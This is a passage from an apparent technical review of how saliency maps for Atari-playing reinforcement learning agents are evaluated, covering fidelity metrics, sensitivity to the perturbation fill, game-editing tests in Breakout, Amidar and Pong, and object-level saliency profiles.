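They divided the Q-values because the Pac-Man agent's values varied widely between states. Of the options they tried, division gave the smallest standard deviation across states. That isn't a strong reason, because a standard deviation depends on the units. Dividing every score by 10 would shrink it tenfold without making the metric more reliable. Division also gives extra weight to states with a Q-value near zero, where a small change in output becomes a large ratio.

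### Different winners for value and advantage

These are the average scores when the screen starts out black. The last column is for maps with random pixel scores.

| | Occlusion | SARFA | Blur | RISE | LIME (best of three) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
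| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA had the best advantage score in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, while occlusion had the best Q-value score in Pac-Man. The researchers conclude that occlusion suits state values and SARFA suits choices of action. The claim about SARFA has better support, since LIME beat occlusion on the Q-value in two of the four games. In Breakout, SARFA scored below a random map on the Q-value.

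All the Q-value curves end at 1, so occlusion's 3.08 in Pac-Man means that the Q-value of partly uncovered screens was, on average, about three times that of the original screen. As in the invented example, this could happen if the map ranked the ghosts last, so that they stayed covered until the end. Such screens are very different from the one the agent actually received.

Consistent with the methods' scores, none of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that the researchers examined marked the game's score display, while the other methods' maps often did. The displayed score can help predict the return without helping to choose a move, as in the games that Zahavy and colleagues mapped. If the display raises every action's Q-value by about the same amount, that increase cancels out of both the advantage and SARFA's softmax shares.

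This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report testing it by blanking the display. If it is right, blanking the display should move all the Q-values together and usually leave the preferred action unchanged. SARFA could also miss the display because the gaps between Q-values are large. In that case, the chosen action's share is close to 1 and hardly responds to small changes.

### The fill decides which map wins

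The results changed completely when the researchers covered the screen with random grey values instead of black. Here are the Pac-Man scores, including two methods that they reran with a different perturbation:

| Map | Output measured | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in random greys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
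| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black circles | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test switched to covering the screen with random greys, occlusion with black squares fell from first place to below a random map, while occlusion with grey squares rose from below a random map to first place. Each map did well when the test covered the screen in a similar way to the map method. Random greys average out to a medium grey, which may be why the grey squares did well in that test. Occlusion showed the same reversal in Frostbite but not in Breakout.

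In this benchmark, blurred SARFA maps did well against random greys and poorly against black. Blurring therefore didn't avoid the arbitrary choice of colour, though people often choose it because it seems to.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best map depends on the fill even for a linear model. Occlusion and RISE are among the optimal methods if the test sets inputs to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are among them if it adds random noise to the inputs. The function f = 3x₁ + x₂ from the first section shows why. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, setting inputs to zero ranked x₂ first. Adding the same noise to either input ranks x₁ first, as the derivative did, because noise in x₁ changes f three times as much as noise in x₂.

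Black and grey fills test different things, and both are valid. Painting an object black on a black background removes it, so Huber, Limmer and André suggest reading a SARFA map of Pac-Man made with black fill as showing which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action. A grey square on an empty corridor also tests how the agent would react if something appeared there. The researchers advise deciding on a question first and then choosing a method that fits it.

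### Starting from an unreal screen

Another weakness of the insertion metric is that it starts from a fully covered screen, which never occurs in the game. Some agents gave this screen a higher Q-value than the original. Others gave it a strongly negative value, which is why some average scores in the benchmark are below zero.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognized a similar danger with photographs. If the first region uncovered on a plain canvas happens to be oval, a classifier may label it a balloon, so they started from a blurred photograph instead. According to Picard and colleagues, 80% of a photo classifier's insertion score comes from images far outside its normal range.

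The alternative is deletion, which starts from the real image and removes the highest-scoring pixels first. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it because the test stays close to the real image. Huber, Limmer and André left it out because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. That concern is reasonable, but their results show that insertion also favours maps made with a matching fill, so running both tests would have been more informative. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* applies deletion to gradient and perturbation maps of a Breakout DQN, and *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) uses both tests with a separate fill for each environment.

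### Random maps, wide spreads and tuning

For the advantage on screens covered in random greys, random maps scored higher than all the original methods in two games: 0.40 against 0.38 for the best method in Frostbite, and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. The test was too noisy to separate the methods, so these small leads don't show that random maps are better. In Space Invaders, the standard deviation across states was about 4, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 for 1,000 independent states, much larger than the 0.02 lead.

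The large differences are more reliable. In Pac-Man with black covering, occlusion's Q-value score of 3.08 has a standard error of about 0.1, and SARFA's score of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.06. These standard errors are somewhat too small, because the states come from continuous play and neighbouring states are similar.

A method with a clearly higher average score can still score lower on many individual screens. SARFA's advantage score in Pac-Man was 1.70 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and occlusion's was 1.23 with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the two varied independently and followed normal distributions, SARFA would score higher on only about 60% of screens. The paper doesn't report how often one method beat another on the same screen.

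Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, measured this kind of inconsistency for an image classifier. They ranked several map methods separately on each of 10,000 images and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The highest agreement for any version of their metrics was 0.48, and people usually consider values below 0.65 unreliable. When they removed the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, the ranking of the methods reversed, and an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, ranked among the best. They tested only one network and say that these problems can occur but won't always.

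In the Atari benchmark, Huber, Limmer and André also tuned the methods on the metric they used to judge them. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the ones with the best insertion scores on ten states from the same stream of play as the final test. They had good reason to tune by computer, because the usual practice is to adjust the settings until the maps look reasonable, which favours convincing maps over accurate ones. But the published scores are closer to each method's best case than to what someone would get with the same settings on a new game.

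The methods weren't tuned equally either. The researchers tested the blur method with ten radii but no other kind of fill, while occlusion and SARFA could switch to black. They also excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map. For occlusion, this ruled out single-pixel squares, which had a combined tuning score of 6.76, and left two-by-two-pixel squares, which scored 2.33. With a longer time limit, the ranking might be different.

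### The same problem in a 2026 medical study

More recent work hasn't settled these choices. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They scored the maps by deletion, where lower is better, and hid parts of the scans in four ways. The fourth, attention masking, makes the network ignore a patch without painting over it.

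| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The top-ranked method switched between Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this could be chance. The comparison with random maps is more informative. All three methods were clearly better than random with attention masking, but with black patches none was much better and HiResCAM was slightly worse. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to unnatural images, since their "black" was far darker than anything in the test scans. Someone who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps worked.

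In their study, Grad-CAM had a problem with the output layer similar to the blur method's. When they averaged its maps over all three diagnoses instead of using the map for one, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512.

Attention masking works only for networks that process an image as separate patches. The Atari DQNs are convolutional and can't skip part of a screen this way, so hiding a region still requires replacing its pixels with other values.

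### Reading a published fidelity score

Two sensible definitions of fidelity can conflict. If a map marks only x₁ in the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1, it passes a sufficiency test because the output stays at 1 when x₂ is removed, but it fails a necessity test because the output also stays at 1 when x₁ is removed instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both tests as standard measures of faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how such measures can give better scores to opposite explanations of the same output.

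A reader who comes across a fidelity score for an agent's maps should therefore ask:

- Which output did the test measure? A good score for the Q-value is little evidence that a map explains the choice of action.
- What did the map method and the test each put in place of the hidden pixels? If they used the same fill, the score needs repeating with another one.
- How did a random map and an edge detector score on the same screens?
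- Does the metric treat an object that lowers the output as important, or does it reward leaving that object until last?
- How often did the winning method win on individual screens?
- Who chose the settings, and did they use different states, or preferably different games, for the final test?

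## Breakout and Amidar: claims from maps tested by changing the game

People mostly use saliency maps to support claims about strategy, such as "the agent aims at the tunnel". Such a claim can be false even if the map scores well on every fidelity test. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers had supported these claims, then tested three of their own by changing the game and checking whether the map and the agent's play changed as expected.

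### Forty-six claims and three experiments

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" surveys 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

| Kind of map | Claims | Offered an explanation | Came with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
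| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treated a bright region as where the agent was focusing. Some of the explanations were impossible to refute by experiment. In Enduro, Yang and colleagues (2018) saw the highlights move from the cars to the counter when the agent had nearly overtaken enough cars for the day, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Zahavy and colleagues' claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy has the same problem, because it includes no prediction of what the agent would do differently if it had understood.

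The figure of 3 in 46 depends heavily on the paper by Yang and colleagues, which contains 17 of the claims. Only two of the 11 papers reported an experiment, so the share is also low when counted by paper.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) tested two of the three claims. Their maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when low on oxygen, and in further games it mostly died of suffocation. All three claims were about an agent's weaknesses, and none of the claims that credited an agent with a skill came with an experiment.

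### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{these objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}.

The tunnel claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to send the ball there. The map shows only that the bricks are salient. The researcher has inferred the other two parts, which don't follow logically from the map, so each needs its own evidence. The last part is about behaviour that anyone can measure.

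The next step is to change something and see whether the claim still holds. Saliency methods already change pixels, but a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any situation in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore edit the game's state, meaning the positions of the ball, bricks and enemies, and let the game draw the new screen. They distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
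|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the player |

A good test changes the game while preserving its semantics. In Breakout, a tunnel is still a tunnel after the board is mirrored, so an agent that has learned about tunnels should treat it as one. A fat-hand change alters more than the experimenter intended, which makes the result hard to interpret.

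Such edits aren't easy to make in the original Atari games, because the emulator doesn't label which part of its memory holds which object. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes rewritten versions of Atari games that a researcher can pause, edit and resume. Atrey and colleagues used the ToyBox versions of Breakout and Amidar. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm closely related to A3C, and made gradient, blur and object maps of the edited games. Unlike the agents Greydanus and colleagues studied, these agents had no LSTM, so they couldn't remember what the screen had looked like before an edit.

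### What a failed test can mean

If the map marks a tunnel on the left of the wall but not an identical one on the right, three different conclusions could follow, and people often treat them as the same.

| Conclusion | What would be true of the tunnel | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The map is unfaithful to the network | The network's outputs don't depend on the two tunnels in the way the map shows | Filling in either tunnel changes the outputs equally |
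| The map is faithful but the reading is wrong | The left tunnel affects the outputs, but the agent isn't aiming at it | The value estimate responds to the tunnel, but the agent's shots don't |
| The agent lacks the symmetric concept | The agent aims at tunnels on the left and has never learned to aim at others | The agent's shots go to a left tunnel but not to an equivalent right one |

If the agent has no general concept of a tunnel, the claim "it aims at tunnels" is also wrong, but "it aims at this tunnel" could be right. More varied training may help in that case, whereas an unfaithful map calls for a better saliency method.

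Maier and colleagues provide a clear example of the first conclusion, because they know how their rebuilt Atari console works. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient from joystick to screen is zero everywhere because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't alter. Someone reading that map would conclude that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number position with a smooth approximation, all the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. For the trained agents in the three tests below, we have to infer the right conclusion from their behaviour.

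### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues started from a frame in which the blur map was bright around a tunnel, like the one that led Greydanus and colleagues to describe a "tunneling mode". They shifted the wall sideways by various distances, expecting the bright region to move with the tunnel and stay about equally bright. Instead, the region became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right.

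This could have been a fat-hand change. The paddle was on the right, so moving the wall also changed how far the tunnel was from the paddle and perhaps how soon the ball could get there. Atrey and colleagues therefore moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, and in another version mirrored the ball, paddle and wall together. The saliency still didn't follow the tunnel. The complete mirror image is the best of these tests, because Breakout should be just as easy to play in either direction. (It would also need to reverse the ball's direction of travel, and the paper mentions only positions.)

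We can't tell from the map alone whether the agent treats the two tunnels differently or the map misrepresents how it treats them. Foley and colleagues had already run a test that helps because it doesn't rely on maps. They gave two PPO-trained agents walls in which one column had only one brick left, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They ran 30 trials for each possible position of that brick and measured how long the agent took to hit it. The median ranged from 17 to 400 time steps, depending on the brick's position.

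Whatever the wall looked like, the agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right, and the one trained for 50 million steps preferred the centre column. Foley and colleagues concluded that each agent was good at making only one specific tunnel. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) launched the ball at 72 different angles, and a PPO agent coped with most of them, including angles it may never have met in training, so the agents weren't simply replaying memorised moves.

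This makes the missing concept the most likely explanation for the Breakout result. The design of these networks doesn't force them to treat left and right alike, and an agent that usually digs in one place may learn little about tunnels elsewhere, so an accurate map of it would be lopsided. The evidence is indirect, however, because Foley and colleagues tested PPO agents and Atrey and colleagues mapped an A2C agent. Counting where the A2C agent sent the ball after each change would have settled the matter. Without that count, the test refutes the general claim about tunnels but doesn't show that the map is unfaithful.

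### Altering the score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of tracks, earns points for each segment covered for the first time, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. The maps nearly always marked the player, but they often marked the displayed score just as strongly. The score display helped Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest network to detect rewards, but in Amidar it might guide the agent's moves. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that plays the same way each time sees the same scores in the same places and could use them to tell which move comes next.

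Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They then correlated the change in total reward with the change in the score's saliency, relative to normal play. These are the results for object maps:

| Displayed score | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | < 0.001 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | < 0.001 |
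| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | < 0.001 |

All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the size of the effect varied. The saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course under every change. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results.

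The correlations are weak, as the researchers note. Even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The researchers also describe the p-values as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but their table shows significant p-values for three of the four. The p-values are unreliable in any case, because they match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although total reward changes little from one step to the next. The researchers also set saliency to zero once an agent had died, so early deaths lowered both reward and saliency, which may explain some of the correlation.

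This test is, if anything, evidence that the map is faithful, because the map marked the score as important and changing the score did affect play. We also shouldn't expect the saliency to change when the score does. In the earlier example f = 3x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ from 1 to 10 raises the output by 27 but leaves the gradient map the same. A map made by removing the score could also stay about the same, if different scores shift the action preferences by similar amounts in different directions.

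The result counts against at least the simple form of the proposed reading. If the agent looked up its next move from the score, a frozen or steadily falling score should hurt play about as much as one that jumps around. But the paper identifies the two jumping scores as the ones that degraded play.

Another possibility is that almost any unfamiliar change disrupts the agent's play. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled in a single track segment before an Amidar game began. This put a trained Q-network agent closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. Changing a patch of similar size that the saliency map didn't highlight would help distinguish reliance on the score from this general fragility.

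### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones. In the standard form, the claim is that enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies, which leads it to avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and regressed each enemy's saliency on its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and repeated the regression. If the claim were right, saliency would fall as distance grew, so the slopes would be negative. The table shows each slope with its correlation in brackets.

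| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, imposed | Blur map, observed | Blur map, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 (−0.036) | −0.001 (−0.001) | −0.052 (−0.204) | −0.374 (−0.126) |
| 2 | −0.001 (−0.298) | 0.013 (0.039) | −0.043 (−0.191) | 0.536 (0.132) |
| 3 | 0.004 (0.119) | −0.008 (−0.022) | −0.065 (−0.283) | −0.039 (−0.008) |
| 4 | −0.008 (−0.275) | −0.011 (−0.028) | −0.103 (−0.320) | −0.005 (0.003) |
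| 5 | 0.001 (0.047) | −0.033 (−0.063) | −0.062 (−0.217) | −0.083 (0.032) |

For object maps, only enemy 4 shows a clear relation in the expected direction during ordinary play, and it disappears when the researchers set the distance themselves. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its published p-value of 0.35.)

In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer to the player (p < 0.00000001 for each), although the paper's text reports no correlation. The correlation is weak, accounting for 4% to 10% of the variation, but it may be what people noticed when they watched the maps. It could be a side effect of the method, because blurring an enemy next to the player also blurs the player, which is nearly always salient.

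Under imposed distances, only enemy 1 kept a significant relation (p = 0.01). With ten such regressions in the table, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in ten. The gradient-map results can't be used as evidence because the paper lists zero for every slope, correlation and p-value under imposed distances, which isn't a possible regression result.

The reading is therefore poorly supported, and there is good evidence about why. In the standard version of Amidar, the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent can survive by learning where they will be without learning that a nearby enemy is dangerous. Tosch and colleagues tested this with an A2C agent by making the enemies move in other ways, such as chasing the player on sight. The agent could still escape by jumping past enemies. When jumping was disabled, it died quickly under every movement rule except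 the timetable it had trained on. The researchers conclude that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

An accurate map of such an agent would show little relation between saliency and distance, and the object maps showed roughly that. The third test is therefore evidence that the reading was wrong because of a missing concept, but it does not establish whether the map is accurate.

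The test also isn't very sensitive. It measures distance as horizontal plus vertical distance on the screen, but an enemy on the player's own track is a greater threat than one equally far away on a track that doesn't lead to the player. If the agent reacted only to enemies a few steps away, a straight line fitted across the whole board could miss that reaction. Placing an enemy in the player's path and recording whether the agent turned would have tested the claimed behaviour.

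### The verdict and the reply

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools. A map can suggest a hypothesis about an agent, but the hypothesis needs other evidence before anyone relies on it. This holds whichever of the three conclusions is true, because the map alone would have misled someone in each case.

These tests don't show that maps of agents are usually wrong. None of the three shows that a map misrepresented its network. They also can't establish how many of the 46 published claims are false, since only the tunnel claim came from earlier papers, and the researchers chose all three because the patterns looked atypical, interesting or popular. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* criticizes Atrey and colleagues for inspecting maps by hand both to form their hypotheses and to check them. That criticism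 is fair for Breakout, where they compared pictures, but less so for Amidar, where they measured saliency and ran regressions.

The best reply from people who still use maps comes from Beylier and colleagues. They accept the survey's finding and agree that maps alone can't show whether a policy uses the features they mark. Their answer is to change how people use maps:

- Add up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of screens, instead of interpreting a few frames.
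- Compare agents that differ in one respect, so that an object's size or brightness can't explain the difference.
- Measure behaviour as well.
- Follow the same screens through training.
- Repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

In one experiment, Beylier and colleagues used a simulated arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a display. The maps gave more weight to the arm's sense of its own position than to vision. The researchers suspected that agents didn't need to look at the buttons because the buttons never moved. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm, and these agents' maps gave the buttons significantly more weight (p = 0.009).

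This supports their explanation, but the new agents also played much worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones and see whether they missed. Even so, the approach is a clear improvement on speculating from single frames. It also largely supports the main point, since an experiment on behaviour has to confirm what the maps suggest.

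### Testing a claim about oxygen

One of the untested claims in the survey is about Seaquest. Nikulin and colleagues (2019) reported that their agent's built-in attention gathered around the oxygen bar as it ran low, and that the submarine responded by rising for air. Here is how someone could test this:

1. **Write the claim in the standard form.** The oxygen bar is salient, so the agent has learned to read how much oxygen is left, and as a result it surfaces when the level is low.
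2. **List other explanations.** The agent might surface after a fixed time, since oxygen runs down as time passes. The bar might also affect only the agent's estimate of future reward, because low oxygen often means that the game is about to end.
3. **Choose a change that separates them.** Pause the game soon after the submarine has refilled its tank and set the oxygen to a low level. In other games, wait until the oxygen is low and then fill the tank. Leave the submarine, divers and enemies where they are. ToyBox doesn't include Seaquest, so the experimenter would first have to find where the emulator stores the oxygen level.
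4. **Write down the predictions first.** An agent that reads the bar should surface early in the first case and stay down longer in the second. An agent that relies on timing should do neither.
5. **Add controls.** Pause and resume some games without changing anything. In others, change something of similar size that the map leaves dark.
6. **Measure behaviour in many games and with several trained agents.** Record how soon the submarine surfaces, along with the action probabilities, the value estimate and the map.

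The results can then distinguish between the possible conclusions:

| After lowering the oxygen | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent surfaces early and the map marks the bar | The claim has passed a real test |
| The agent surfaces early but the map leaves the bar dark | The map is unfaithful, because it misses something the agent uses |
| The value estimate falls but the agent doesn't surface early | The bar matters to the network, but the reading is wrong |
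| Neither the outputs nor the behaviour change, although the map marks the bar | The map is probably unfaithful |
| The agent surfaces early in some parts of the sea but not in others | The agent has learned something narrower than the claim |

The third result is possible, as Rosynski and colleagues' Seaquest agent showed. If the agent has an LSTM, the experimenter should also make only one change per game, because the LSTM may retain the oxygen level from before the edit.

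## Pong and Breakout: maps compared with behaviour when objects are hidden, recoloured or added

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and researchers usually report the agent's points minus the opponent's, which gives a score between −21 and 21. To play well, an agent has to move its paddle to the ball's height and send the ball past the opponent.

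*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents saliency maps of PPO and DQN agents that had mastered Pong. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and left it playing as before, the agents could no longer play.

### A cue that nearly always agrees with the ball

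Delfosse and colleagues found the fault in an agent they designed, whose decisions a person can read. The agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The correlation is probably lower when a skilled agent hits shots that the opponent can't reach. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be easier to follow.

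The PPO agent averaged 16.4 with the opponent visible, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. It did about as badly as random play when the opponent was hidden. A DQN that had easily beaten the opponent also could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

Pong is still playable when the opponent is hidden. The researchers trained a version of their readable agent without the opponent in its inputs, and it averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play the version with the hidden opponent.

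The maps could not have exposed the problem because a sound agent also needs all three objects:

| Object | Use to an agent that tracks the ball | Use to an agent that tracks the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Where to move the paddle | When the ball will arrive |
| Opponent's paddle | Where to aim the shot | Where to move the paddle |
| Own paddle | How far it has to move | How far it has to move |

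An accurate map would mark all three objects for both agents, so it wouldn't distinguish the agents well. Ordinary play wouldn't either. If b is the ball's height and o is the height of the opponent's paddle, o is nearly always close to b. An agent that moves its paddle to 0.9o + 0.1b therefore also ends up close to b, and training does little to change this behaviour.

Delfosse and colleagues write that their results call the faithfulness of such maps into question, but I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The maps correctly marked the opponent as something the agents depended on. The mistake was to assume that the agents used the opponent only for aiming. Greydanus and colleagues also inferred how their Pong agent played from where its map was bright. That map hardly marked the ball, and their reading is untested.

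Moving the opponent's paddle could have been more informative than blurring or erasing it, which shows only that the paddle matters. If someone redrew the opponent's paddle ten pixels higher and the agent then moved its own paddle too high, that would be direct evidence that the agent was following the opponent.

### An opponent that stops moving

Hiding the opponent creates a screen the agent has never seen, so the agent might fail just because the screen is unfamiliar. A second test keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers overwrite the console's memory, resetting the opponent's height to its previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

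Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a collection of such altered games, report these average scores:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent that freezes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO, trained on the altered version | not reported | 18.1 |
| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The second row shows that an agent can learn the altered game. People did about equally well in both versions, though they were weak players and some of the study's averages cover only three people. The first agent still did better than random play. If it lost every game by 12.6 points, it would have scored about 8 points per game, so it must have returned some balls.

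In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of agent. Five went from winning to losing heavily, including DQN (from 19 to −15) and PPO (from 18 to −15). IMPALA, another actor-critic method, fell only from 9 to 6, so agents do not always come to rely on the opponent.

### Most changes hurt most agents

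In the same study, about 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played an altered version, usually an easier one. Their average scores held up or improved in 13 of the games, while most agents got much worse. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 when all the cars were stopped.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, uses Atari games rewritten from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the original games performed worse in most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some edits change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score in those games isn't evidence of a shortcut.

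The size of the drop in performance depends on the edit and on how researchers average the results. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found that PPO agents playing from pixels lost only about 7% of their performance across altered versions of ten games. The agents lost 88% when the researchers shifted the whole picture slightly without cutting off any of the game. The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it could hide a collapse in one or two games.

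A saliency map can mark the ball correctly without showing whether the network uses the ball's distance from the paddle or its absolute position on the screen. Shifting the whole picture can distinguish the two, because it changes only the absolute position.

Since so many edits hurt, a drop in score means little without controls like those proposed for the oxygen test.

### Adding up saliency by object

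Beylier and colleagues included such controls. They call their saliency totals for each object a hierarchical attention profile. ("Attention" here means saliency, not a built-in attention module.) They calculate it as follows:

1. Collect 50 inputs of four frames each, in which all the chosen objects are visible and none overlap. Label the pixels of each object.
2. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the network's output back to its last hidden layer, which has 512 units. Keep the smallest set of units that accounts for 90% of the relevance.
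3. Trace each of these units back to the screen and add up the relevance within each object.
4. Weight these sums by the relevance of the units, add them together, and average over the 50 inputs.

In symbols, the score of object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) Rₖ,ₒ(x)

where N is the number of inputs x, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₖ,ₒ(x) is the part of that unit's own relevance that falls on the object.

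Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3. The first gives 0.5 of its relevance to the ball and 0.2 to the bricks, and the second gives 0.1 to the ball and 0.8 to the bricks. The ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, and the bricks score 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36. If these were the only labelled objects, their shares would be 48% and 52%.

The researchers repeated the calculation throughout training on the same 50 inputs, so any change in the profile had to come from the network's weights. The inputs came from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents, and could be unfamiliar to agents trained with other algorithms. In Breakout, the researchers also collected new inputs at each measurement. The profiles differed at some points in training, but the final results were similar.

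### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average. All the agents had the same network design up to the output layer.

Early in training, the profiles developed in much the same way. The shares of the bricks and the score display fell while those of the ball and paddle rose, and this happened before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later the algorithms diverged. The bricks' share rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO. The game score would not have revealed this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points. (DQN reached about 200.)

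The researchers then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

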